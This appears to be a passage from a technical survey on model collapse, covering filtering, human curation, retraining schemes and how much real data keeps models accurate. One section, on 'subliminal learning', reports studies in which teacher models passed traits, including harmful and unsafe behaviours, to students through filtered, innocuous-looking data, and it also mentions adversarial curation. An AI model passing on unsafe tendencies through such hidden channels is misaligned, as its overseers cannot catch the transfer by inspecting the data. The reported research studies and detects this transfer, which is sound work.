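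For summaries, medical notes and most other text, no exact checker exists, so developers often use another model as a judge. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a judge that has its own estimate of the truth and rejects examples too far from it. This filter reduces random error, but over enough rounds of filtering and retraining it moves the model to the judge's estimate. The judge's strictness affects only how quickly this happens. If patients' true average blood pressure is 120 and the judge's estimate is 122, a model that starts at 130 improves at first, but one that starts at 121 gets worse, because both end up at 122.

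The early gains from filtering can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its digits ended up looking about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images, while retraining without filtering severely degraded them. The improvement came from the judge, which had information that the 500 images didn't contain.

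In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a filter to bring the model's estimate closer to the truth in each round. They prove that this prevents collapse if the filter corrects large errors strongly enough. But the filter learns what the truth is from examples labelled as good, so it inherits any bias in those labels.

Filtering synthetic data against incomplete real data can introduce such a bias. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organizations that each hold only part of the relevant data and filter synthetic examples by how well they match that part. It reports that these filters discard valid examples of types that are rare in the local data, which speeds up the loss of diversity over repeated rounds. The filters do the most damage where real data are scarcest and synthetic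 data are most needed. For example, a hospital that has treated few children might reject realistic notes about children as errors.

### Repeated curation by people

Image generators often show users several pictures and let them choose one. The chosen pictures can then enter the training data of later models, as happened with JourneyDB, a collection of images from the Midjourney service. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the effect of repeatedly training models on such curated data.

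In their model, each picture has a reward r(x), and a user chooses among K pictures with probabilities proportional to e^(r(x)). When K is large, one round of choosing and retraining multiplies each picture's probability by e^(r(x)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, the multiplier is e^(t·r(x)). The preference training described earlier would give the same result with a penalty β of 1/t, so each further round is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

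The drift is large even if users choose between only two pictures. In the earlier case, 60% of people prefer A to B and the model starts by producing both equally often. A's share rises to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without real data, the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward among those it could produce at the start.

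One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round, the researchers generated 50,000 images and selected 2,500. When they favoured images that a classifier labelled as airplanes, airplanes came to dominate. When they favoured images that the classifier was confident about, regardless of class, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A quality filter can therefore change the proportions of groups even when it doesn't select by group.

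Adding real data in each round limits the drift. When two thirds of the training data were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward still rose. If users choose among four pictures and 10% of the training data are curated, the theoretical upper bound on the KL divergence from the real distribution is 0.41, assuming each model learns its training distribution perfectly. Adding real data may not be enough if some curators are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't undo choices designed to mislead the model.

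People's preferences may also change as they see more generated pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by letting preferences move towards the model's average output. With curated data alone, almost any output can then take over if it starts with a large enough advantage. If every round includes enough real data, the model and its users settle at a single outcome wherever they started, and the developer's choice of real data influences that outcome.

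### What content filters miss

A filter that checks each example separately may pass data that change a model in unexpected ways. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported one such effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding any output that referred to the trait, they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after this training. Teachers trained to behave harmfully also passed that tendency on through numbers.

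Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, which had a favourite animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and another model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The researchers trained students on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared them with students of a teacher that had no favourite animal. Preference for the teacher's favourite was 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles, but only two to four points higher for wolves, elephants and owls. Preference also rose when the teacher paraphrased insults about its favourite animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

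The instruction to love owls slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers the teacher writes. A filter that accepts nearly all well-formed lists leaves those probabilities almost unchanged, and the student learns them. If the student started as a copy of the teacher, the weight change that best reproduces the numbers can also reproduce the love of owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) presents evidence that the link between owls and particular numbers arises by chance from the weights. Adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

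This explanation implies that the student needs the same base model as the teacher, and most experiments with unrelated data support that. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and students were trained on the answers. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters, while one with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

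However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that the condition isn't absolute. They tested many training settings on small Pythia models and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did. With a shared base model, 97% of students did so, with a median increase of 35 points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A few increases were much larger, up to 61 points, but the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

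Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained a small add-on to the weights (LoRA), not when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student named cats 87% of the time when they trained the smallest add-on and 3% when they trained all the weights. But the effect grew stronger with more distinct examples, and training all the weights required far more of them. A large synthetic data set could therefore transmit a trait that a small trial doesn't reveal.

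Filtering may even add to the signal that passes a trait from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed so much of the biased teachers' output that only 22 to 52 of the 60 prompts had any text left, while the unbiased teachers kept text for all 60. The set of surviving prompts could reveal the trait, even if every surviving text is harmless. This can't fully explain the transfer, because larger models still passed on the trait when the filter kept most of their output.

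Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. The trait may also be detectable in the data as a whole. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that makes a data set most probable under the teacher's base model. Given only lists of numbers, the search produced a prompt naming the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs.

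## Retraining when each generation replaces the last

Under the replace scheme, each model trains only on the output of the model before it. Each training set is a finite sample of what the previous model could produce, so information about the real distribution disappears even if every model fits its training data perfectly and the developer samples at a temperature of 1 with no truncation or filter.

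### Rare types that never return

Suppose 0.1% of a model's output belongs to some rare type, and the next model is trained on 1,000 examples sampled from that output. On average, one example will be of the rare type, but the chance of getting none is (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 37%. A model that perfectly fits a training set without the type will never produce it, so no later model can learn it. If the type does appear, its share may have gone up or down, and the next sample starts from the new share.

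The type's share stays at 0.1% on average in every generation, because sampling adds as many examples of the type as it removes, on average. But a share can stop changing only when it reaches 0% or 100%. For the average to stay at 0.1%, the type must eventually take over in 0.1% of runs and disappear in the other 99.9%. Shumailov and colleagues use this argument to show that any distribution over a finite list of types ends up as a single type repeated forever. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when a gene variant spreads through a small population or vanishes from it by chance.

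The end may be a long way off. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the time to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. Their formula gives these chances that a type has disappeared:

| Examples in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
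| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 3% | 68% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 14% |

In a set of 10,000 medical notes, a condition that starts out in 1% of them (100 notes) would probably survive 100 generations, but one that starts out in 0.2% (20 notes) probably wouldn't. Most conditions that appear in only one note vanish within a few generations, and a large collection of text contains a great many things that occur only once.

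Common types last much longer. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows how to find the expected number of generations until only one type is left by solving a set of linear equations. For two types that start out equally common, that number is about 140 with 100 examples per generation and about 14,000 with 10,000 examples.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

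With a continuous quantity, the distribution narrows and drifts. Suppose patients' blood pressure follows a bell curve with variance σ². A developer estimates its mean and variance from n = 100 readings, draws 100 new readings from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. If V is the variance of the current curve, then

new mean = old mean + a random error with variance V/n

new V = old V × R

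R is a random factor that averages 1 if the developer uses the usual unbiased formula for the variance. With 100 readings, R typically differs from 1 by about 14%.

Because R averages 1, the expected variance never changes. But the variance in a typical run shrinks, because a rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 98% of the original. The average of log R is about −1/n, or −0.01 for n = 100, so after 100 generations the logarithm of the variance has typically fallen by about 1. That leaves e^(−1), or about 37%, of the original variance.

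The average variance over many runs stays at σ² because the variance grows in a minority of runs while it shrinks in the rest. After 100 generations, about a quarter of runs have a larger variance than they started with, and a few have a much larger one. After 1,000 generations, only about 1% have a larger variance than they started with, and the typical variance has fallen by a factor of more than 20,000. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

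The mean, meanwhile, takes a random walk. Each generation adds an independent error whose squared size is σ²/n on average, so after k generations

expected squared error of the mean = kσ²/n

With 100 readings per generation, the expected squared error of the mean reaches σ² after 100 generations and keeps growing. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) derived this growth in *The Curse of Recursion*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, and concluded that the model ends up arbitrarily far from the truth on average. In any single run, though, the mean eventually stops moving because the readings become almost identical. For large samples, half of all runs stop within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the true mean. The expected squared error keeps growing because of the rare runs in which the variance has become very large.

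Both effects slow in proportion to the sample size. With a million readings per generation, the typical variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value. Suresh and colleagues therefore suggest that collapse could be very slow in practice if real training comes close to the best possible estimate.

A small bias in the variance estimate speeds up the loss. If the developer divides by n instead of n − 1 when calculating the variance, as maximum likelihood does, each generation loses a further 1%, and the typical variance after 100 generations is about 14% of the original instead of 37%. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that removing such biases slows the loss of diversity.

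The developer could also draw more readings in each successive generation. The expected squared error of the mean is then σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …), which stays finite if the sample sizes grow somewhat faster than linearly with the generation number. Systematic errors require faster growth. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which every estimate is also too high by one over the square root of its sample size. These errors all have the same sign, so they add up without cancelling, and the sample sizes have to grow faster than the square of the generation number.

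### Linear growth of error in regression

The bell curve's mean stops drifting as its variance shrinks to zero, but in regression the errors can keep accumulating. *Model Collapse Demystified* analyzes a chain of linear models in which the first learns from real labels and each later one learns from labels produced by the model before it. The inputs always come from the real distribution, and every generation adds fresh random noise to the labels.

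Each model's rule equals the previous rule plus a new estimation error. These errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. With d inputs, T₀ examples for each earlier model and T for the last one, the error after g generations of synthetic labelling is approximately

σ²d/(T − d) + g·σ₀²d/(T₀ − d)

where σ₀² is the noise in the earlier labels and σ² the noise in the last set. The first term is the ordinary error of a model trained on T real examples. The second grows by the same amount in every generation.

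With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples per generation, each generation adds error equal to about 1% of the noise variance, so ten generations add about 10% and a hundred add about 100%. Giving the last model a million examples would almost eliminate the error from its own limited sample but leave the error inherited from earlier generations unchanged, because the extra examples only help it learn the previous model's rule more exactly. If the true rule accounts for ten times as much variation as the noise does, then after about 1,000 generations, predicting the same value for every input would be more accurate than using the model.

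Increasing the sample size with each generation also limits the error. If the mth generation has m(log m)² times as many examples as the first, the total error stays within about three times the error from training on real data. The hundredth generation then needs more than 2,000 times as many examples as the first.

The error grows much faster if each model has fewer examples than input variables, even when the labels contain no noise. Least squares then gives the smallest rule that fits the examples, which captures only the part of the true rule that those examples determine. With 300 input variables and 150 new examples in each generation, each model keeps on average half of what was left of the rule, measured by its squared length. After ten generations, about 0.1% remains. If every generation used the same 150 input points, the loss would occur only in the first generation, because later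 models would recover the same part of the rule.

### Errors that recur in every generation

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to the three sources of error described at the start: finite samples, a model that can't represent the distribution, and a training procedure that doesn't find the best fit. They consider finite samples the main cause.

When a model cannot represent the distribution, the damage is lasting, but this limitation by itself does damage only once. For example, after a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, the next bell curve can fit its output perfectly, so nothing further changes without other errors. By contrast, each generation adds new sampling error, and a training procedure that favours certain patterns can favour them again every time.

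Shumailov and colleagues also divide collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails, and in late collapse it converges to a distribution that has little in common with the original and often has much less variance. In the medical notes, rare conditions would disappear during early collapse while notes on common ones still looked normal, so a developer who checked only average quality could miss it.

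Sampling settings can cause both stages far sooner than chance does. Suppose 10% of a model's output belongs to a minority type, and the developer samples at a temperature of 0.7 in every generation. By the temperature formula given earlier, the minority's share falls to about 4% in the first generation, 1% in the second and 0.2% in the third. Three rounds at 0.7 have the same effect as one round at 0.7³, or about 0.34.

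In a set of 10,000 examples, chance alone would typically move the 10% share up or down by about 0.3 percentage points per generation. The temperature lowers it by six points in the first generation alone. Using more examples would reduce the random changes but not the effect of the temperature.

For a bell curve, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 multiplies the variance by 0.7 in each generation, leaving less than 3% after ten generations. This narrowing also keeps the mean near its starting point. With 100 readings per generation, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds about 0.03σ², whereas at a temperature of 1 it grows without limit. A developer who samples this way gets output that stays typical of the original data but soon has almost no variety.

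### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models using OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, had it write a synthetic set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and continued for nine generations. To create each set, they divided the original articles into 64-token passages and had the current model continue each one for another 64 tokens. They ran the chain five times.

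Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is e raised to the average log-loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The model's perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. In the chain that kept no original training data, they report that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, a summary of the experiment, gives a perplexity of 53 for the ninth generation. Measured by log-loss, that model had lost a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning on real articles, so it was still much better than the model without fine-tuning.

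The deterioration was more visible in the text itself. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with sentences about architecture, although some of the facts were wrong. The ninth-generation model's continuation soon turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, which was trained on real articles, to measure how probable the later models' text was. A growing share of that text was very probable under the first model, which fits the loss of tails. But later models also produced some sequences that the first model would almost never have written, so they had added errors of their own as well as losing variety.

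In a second chain, every training set included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The two chains aren't fully comparable, because these models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, but the result suggests that a modest amount of real text makes a large difference.

The chain without original training data still drew on the real articles. Its prompts came from them in every generation, which helped preserve the topics. The researchers also used real validation text to choose the best model in each generation as the basis for the next, and they note that collapse could be worse without this selection.

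### What beam search confounds

The models generated their text with a five-way beam search, which probably made the damage worse. At each step, the search extends the five most probable beginnings found so far and keeps the five most probable results. At the end, it returns the most probable sequence it has found. The search involves no randomness, so the same model always continues a given passage in the same way.

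The theory assumes that each training set is a random sample from the previous model. Beam search instead looks for the model's most probable text and ignores nearly everything else, much as sampling at a very low temperature would. The rise in perplexity therefore combines at least two effects that the experiment can't separate: the loss of information from retraining and the narrowing caused by the developer's choice of beam search.

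Beam search can harm output even without retraining. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that it made GPT-2 produce generic and repetitive text on open-ended tasks. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search.

Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repetition explained their result. They penalized repeated phrases, and perplexity roughly doubled because the penalty pushed the models toward less suitable continuations. Suppressing repetition therefore doesn't prevent collapse, though this test doesn't show what would have happened with ordinary sampling.

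*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compares six ways of choosing tokens more directly, using a similar chain on the same collection of articles with two other small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. The two methods without randomness, beam search and always taking the most probable token, led to the most severe collapse, with rapid damage in the early generations that then levelled off. With random sampling, the models got worse at a roughly steady rate. Retraining on synthetic text alone therefore does harm under ordinary sampling too, but the OPT-125m figures probably overstate how fast the harm occurs.

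*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also used OPT-125m, wikitext2 and a five-way beam search, so its results may share the same bias.

These results are also limited because all the language models were fine-tuned. Shumailov and colleagues did not train them from scratch in each generation because of the cost and carbon emissions, and the 2023 preprint describes the results as only early signs of collapse. They did train simpler models from scratch. A mixture of two bell curves, refitted to samples of 1,000 points, was badly distorted after 50 generations and had shrunk almost to a point after 2,000. They also trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them, on handwritten digits. After 20 generations, the digits had blended together so much that the original classes were hard to recognize.

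### Image models trained from scratch

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained larger image models from scratch in every generation. They first trained StyleGAN2, a GAN, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. Each later model trained only on images generated by the one before it, using as many images as the original dataset.

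They also varied a setting, λ, that controls how closely the samples keep to the most typical images. At λ = 1, the models sample without restriction, and lower values give better-looking but less varied images. For a bell curve, λ multiplies the variance, as a temperature would. In StyleGAN2, λ is the existing truncation setting, and in the diffusion model, lowering it corresponds to stronger guidance.

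| Measure | No restriction (λ = 1) | Typical images favoured (λ = 0.7 for faces, 0.5 for digits) |
|---|---|---|
| FID, the distance from real images | Rises | Rises |
| Precision, the quality of individual images | Falls | Rises |
| Recall, the variety of images | Falls | Falls faster |

Without the restriction, the faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger in each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. With a mild restriction (λ = 0.8), the digits stayed legible, but by the tenth generation the model produced little more than one version of each digit. Developers usually favour good-looking images, so the second outcome is more likely in practice. It is also harder to notice, because each image looks fine on its own.

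The damage appeared within five generations, whereas the variance of a bell curve fitted to 70,000 readings would take about 70,000 generations to fall to 37% of its starting value. Part of the difference may arise because an image model has to estimate vastly more quantities than the two that define a bell curve. Recurring training errors are another likely cause. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that the cross-hatching is a by-product of StyleGAN2's design. If so, each new model would add the pattern again to images that already had it, however many images it was trained on.

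In these experiments, new data replace old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that earlier studies largely assumed this, but that in practice data may accumulate.

### Constant averages and runs that end in collapse

With both the rare type and the bell curve, the average over many runs doesn't change, but each run loses its variety. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) explains why this happens in a broad class of models called exponential families. *Physical Review Letters* published a later version in May 2026, with Di Sarra as a fourth author.

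A model in an exponential family describes each example x by a list of statistics, φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, and gives it a probability proportional to

e^(θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …)

The model learns the parameters θ. For a medical note, one statistic could be 1 if the note concerns the rare condition and 0 otherwise, and another could be the number of symptoms the note mentions.

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. In an exponential family, these parameters make the model's expected statistics equal the averages in the training data. If the notes in the training set mention 3.2 symptoms on average, the fitted model also produces 3.2 on average. The next training set comes from that model, so its expected average is 3.2 as well. The average therefore has no tendency to rise or fall from one generation to the next, or to return to its earlier value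 after a chance change.

A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. A bounded martingale eventually settles, so the averages in each run must too. They can settle only where a new sample is certain to have the same averages as the last one, which means every example in the training set has the same value for each statistic. Jangjoo and colleagues call these absorbing states because a run that enters one never leaves.

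An absorbing state can still contain varied examples, because the loop removes variety only in the features the model uses. Suppose those features are the number of symptoms in a note and the square of that number. A run might end with exactly three symptoms in every note, while all combinations of three remain equally likely.

Jangjoo and colleagues also find that, for a given sample size, models with more parameters lose variety faster. This supports the idea that image models can deteriorate sooner than a bell curve would.

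### One outside data point per generation

The best-known result of this work is that a single example from outside the loop can prevent collapse, but only if one is added in every generation.

Surprisingly, this works even when the synthetic examples vastly outnumber the real one. Suppose each training set contains n synthetic notes and one new real note. The real note moves the expected share of the rare condition towards its true value by about 1/n of the gap. Random sampling also changes the share, with a variance proportional to 1/n. A larger synthetic set therefore weakens the correction and the random drift equally, so the balance between them stays the same.

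With m outside examples from P in each generation, and maximum likelihood throughout, the long-run probability of finding the model at parameters θ is proportional to

e^(−2m·KL(P‖Q_θ))

where Q_θ is the model's distribution at those parameters. The formula favours parameters that bring the model close to P, and it does so more strongly as m grows. The number of synthetic examples doesn't appear in it.

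A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be far from matching the target. If two types each make up half of P and one real example enters per generation, the formula implies that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely in the long run. The model no longer gets stuck, but its proportions are no guide to the real ones. If the rare condition's true share is 1%, its long-run average share is also 1%, but only because the condition occasionally becomes far too common. More than 80% of the time, its share is below 0.01%, or less than one note in 10,000.

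A type's share in the model varies less as more real examples are added in each generation. If the type's true share is s and each generation adds m new real examples, the long-run variance of its share in the model is s(1 − s)/(2m + 1), the same as for an estimate from 2m + 1 real examples. Keeping the rare condition's share at 1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points would take about 1,200 new real notes in each generation.

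According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), one outside data point could be enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. For example, if a developer adds the same note about influenza at each retraining, that note will never bring back a rare condition that has disappeared from the data.

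They also consider a prior, which adds a preference for certain parameter values to the fit. Regularization, a common way to keep a model's parameters small, has the same effect. A prior prevents collapse in some of their models without any outside data. In another, where the model generates counts and the prior favours small ones, every count still goes to zero. When a prior does prevent collapse, it keeps the model varied but adds no new information about P, so the variety may reflect the developer's assumptions more than the real distribution.

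The result is proved only for exponential families. The proof assumes that the sample is large relative to the number of parameters and that the model's distribution determines those parameters uniquely. Neither assumption holds for a large language model, in which very different weights can produce nearly the same output. Training such a model also doesn't find the exact maximum of the likelihood. King's College London reports similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the researchers hope to test larger networks next. Even if drift and correction balance in the same way in those networks, the number of real examples they would need to keep their rare cases is unknown.

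## Retraining when real data is kept or added

A developer who retrains a model on its own output can keep the original data, add new real data in each generation, or do both. Keeping the original data usually stops the error from growing without limit. Reducing the error towards zero requires new real data, and recent theorems show how much is enough in some simple cases.

### Why keeping old data limits the error

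Suppose a developer estimates patients' average blood pressure from n real readings. The developer then draws n synthetic readings centred on that estimate, adds them to the real ones, and takes the average of the whole pool as the next estimate. The current estimate is already the average of everything in the pool, so the synthetic readings move it only by their own random error. Once the pool holds t sets, the newest set makes up 1/t of it, so

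new estimate = old estimate + (random error of the newest set)/t

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. If the first set contributes 1 unit of squared error, the second contributes 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Under replace, every set contributes 1 unit, so the total after t sets is t.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same contrast for the chain of linear models described earlier, in which each model learns from its predecessors' labels. With d inputs, T examples per generation and label noise σ², the error of the t-th model is

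under replace: t · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

under accumulate: (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The tenth model's error is therefore 10 times the first model's under replace and 1.55 times under accumulate. For the hundredth model, the figures are 100 and 1.63.

The larger amount of data explains only part of the difference. If the t-th model trains on t sets' worth of data, all generated by the previous model, the contributions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their total is 2.9 for the tenth model and grows slowly without limit.

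For the bell curve refitted to its own samples, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out where accumulation leads. With n readings per generation, the average variance settles at

σ² · sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)

With 100 readings, this is 98.4% of the original variance, and the expected squared error of the mean settles at 0.016σ². After 100 generations of replacing the data, the typical variance had fallen to 37% of the original and the expected squared error of the mean had reached σ².

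If random sampling is the only source of error and each generation has 10,000 medical notes, accumulation raises the typical error in the rare condition's share from about 0.10 percentage points to about 0.13 in the long run. The original notes on the condition also stay in the pool, so random sampling cannot permanently remove the condition.

### Language models, molecules and faces

To test accumulation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each generation, the current model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. When the new data replaced the old, the loss on held-out stories rose for every model, and faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. By the eighth generation of replacement,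 the largest model was producing made-up words such as "possibilitant". When the new data was added to the old, the loss stayed level or fell.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic too. The experiment shows how far later models move from their first training set, whatever its source.

Each model went through its training data once, so when data accumulated, the later models also trained for longer. That may be why the loss sometimes fell. Longer training doesn't explain the whole difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, although more slowly.

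Kazdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. The loss on real examples rose under replace but not under accumulate.

The details varied with the kind of model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained diffusion models on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. When synthetic shapes replaced the earlier data in each generation, nearly all the damage came in the first generation trained on them. When synthetic shapes were added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed roughly constant for eight generations.

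For variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces, however, accumulating data only slowed the damage. When the data was replaced, the models ended up producing a single face. When it accumulated, the error rose much more slowly and the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues in which image models trained on a much smaller data set deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

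Systematic errors could explain the autoencoders' slow decline. The formulas above assume that each model's errors are random and average zero. Suppose instead that each model writes about the rare condition only a fifth as often as its training notes do, as in the first example. Under replace, the condition would appear in about one in 200 million of the tenth model's training notes. Under accumulate, it would appear in 0.17% of them. The share falls far more slowly under accumulate, but it still falls towards zero. An autoencoder that leaves out some of the glasses in every generation would lose them in the same way.

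### A fixed training budget

Under accumulate, the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. To reduce the computation, Kazdan and colleagues tested a scheme that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. They compared it with replace and accumulate on bell curves, linear regression, two kinds of language-model training and kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. In all five cases, the loss on real data ended up between the losses under the other two schemes, and it usually levelled off. In the version published in 2025, they describe the deterioration as "slow and gradual".

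In the blood pressure example, the expected squared error levels off at 1.64 times the first model's when every model trains on the whole pool, and at about 2.9 times when each model trains on a sample from it. The error is larger with sampling because each draw introduces a new sampling error, which enters the pool through the model's output.

A rare condition is also less likely to be lost permanently under this scheme than under replace. If a training sample contains no notes on the condition, the model trained on that sample may never write about it, but the original notes stay in the pool and a later sample can include them. The chance of this falls as the pool grows. After 100 generations without new real data, only about 1% of a training sample comes from the original real notes.

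Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training set by fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. Taken separately, the number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss and their share explained 34%. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it, and removing all the synthetic examples sometimes helped more than doubling the real data. Keeping the original data in a growing pool preserves the number of real examples but not their share, so it may protect a model only partly.

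### How accumulation can fail

Barzilai and Shamir proved in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) that accumulation works for a much wider range of models than bell curves and linear regression. With n examples per generation and maximum likelihood training, every model's total variation distance from P is at most a constant times 1/√n, with high probability. The bound doesn't grow with the number of generations, provided n exceeds a power of the logarithm of that number.

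The proof requires three main conditions. Every model in the family must give positive probability to the same examples, those probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameters, and every change in the parameters must change the distribution detectably. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. The third is doubtful for large networks, because different weights can produce the same output.

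They also show that, without smoothness, a model can end up far from the target even when all the original data stay in its training set. The target in their example spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1. The models have a parameter α, which is zero for the target. As α rises, the model puts a little probability between 2 and 3, including a spike that gets narrower very quickly. Fitting the first model to n real examples gives an α of about 1/(2n), and its distribution is almost exactly right. But when this model produces n examples, there is a fixed chance that at least one lies between 2 and 3, however large n is. A larger α, with an extremely narrow spike on that example, can then make the second model's training data far more probable, so fitting the second model moves it far from the target.

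That example needs a different family of models for each sample size. Barzilai and Shamir construct another family that fails at every sample size n, after a number of generations that can grow as slowly as log log n. Both constructions are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think it unlikely that accumulation could fail this way in a smooth family. But the constructions prove that learning well from real data isn't enough to make accumulation safe.

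### How much fresh real data is enough

Without new real data, accumulation never removes the first model's error. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies the case where each generation's new batch is partly real. The developer adds the batch to the pool and fits a bell curve to the whole pool, without knowing which examples are real.

Let r be the real share of the new batch and w the batch's share of the enlarged pool. The synthetic examples centre on the current estimate, so on average they leave its distance from the truth unchanged. The real ones pull it towards the truth, which gives

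expected new gap = old gap × (1 − r·w)

The product of these factors goes to zero exactly when the sum of r·w over all generations is infinite. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimated mean, the estimated covariance and the fitted distribution each converge to the truth if and only if this sum is infinite.

If all batches are the same size, w is about 1/t in generation t, so the criterion depends on the sum of r/t over generations. The table shows the result for three ways of choosing the real share.

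| Real share of batch t | Real share at t = 1,000,000 | Sum of r/t up to generation t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant r | r | About r·log t, which grows without limit | Converges |
| 1/log t | 7.2% | About log(log t), which grows without limit | Converges |
| 1/(log t)² | 0.5% | Approaches a finite value, with about 1/log t still to come | Doesn't converge |

The last two results follow from the integrals of 1/(t log t) and 1/(t(log t)²), which are log(log t) and −1/log t. Convergence in the second case is slow. The gap shrinks roughly as 1/log t, so going from 1,000 generations to a million only halves it.

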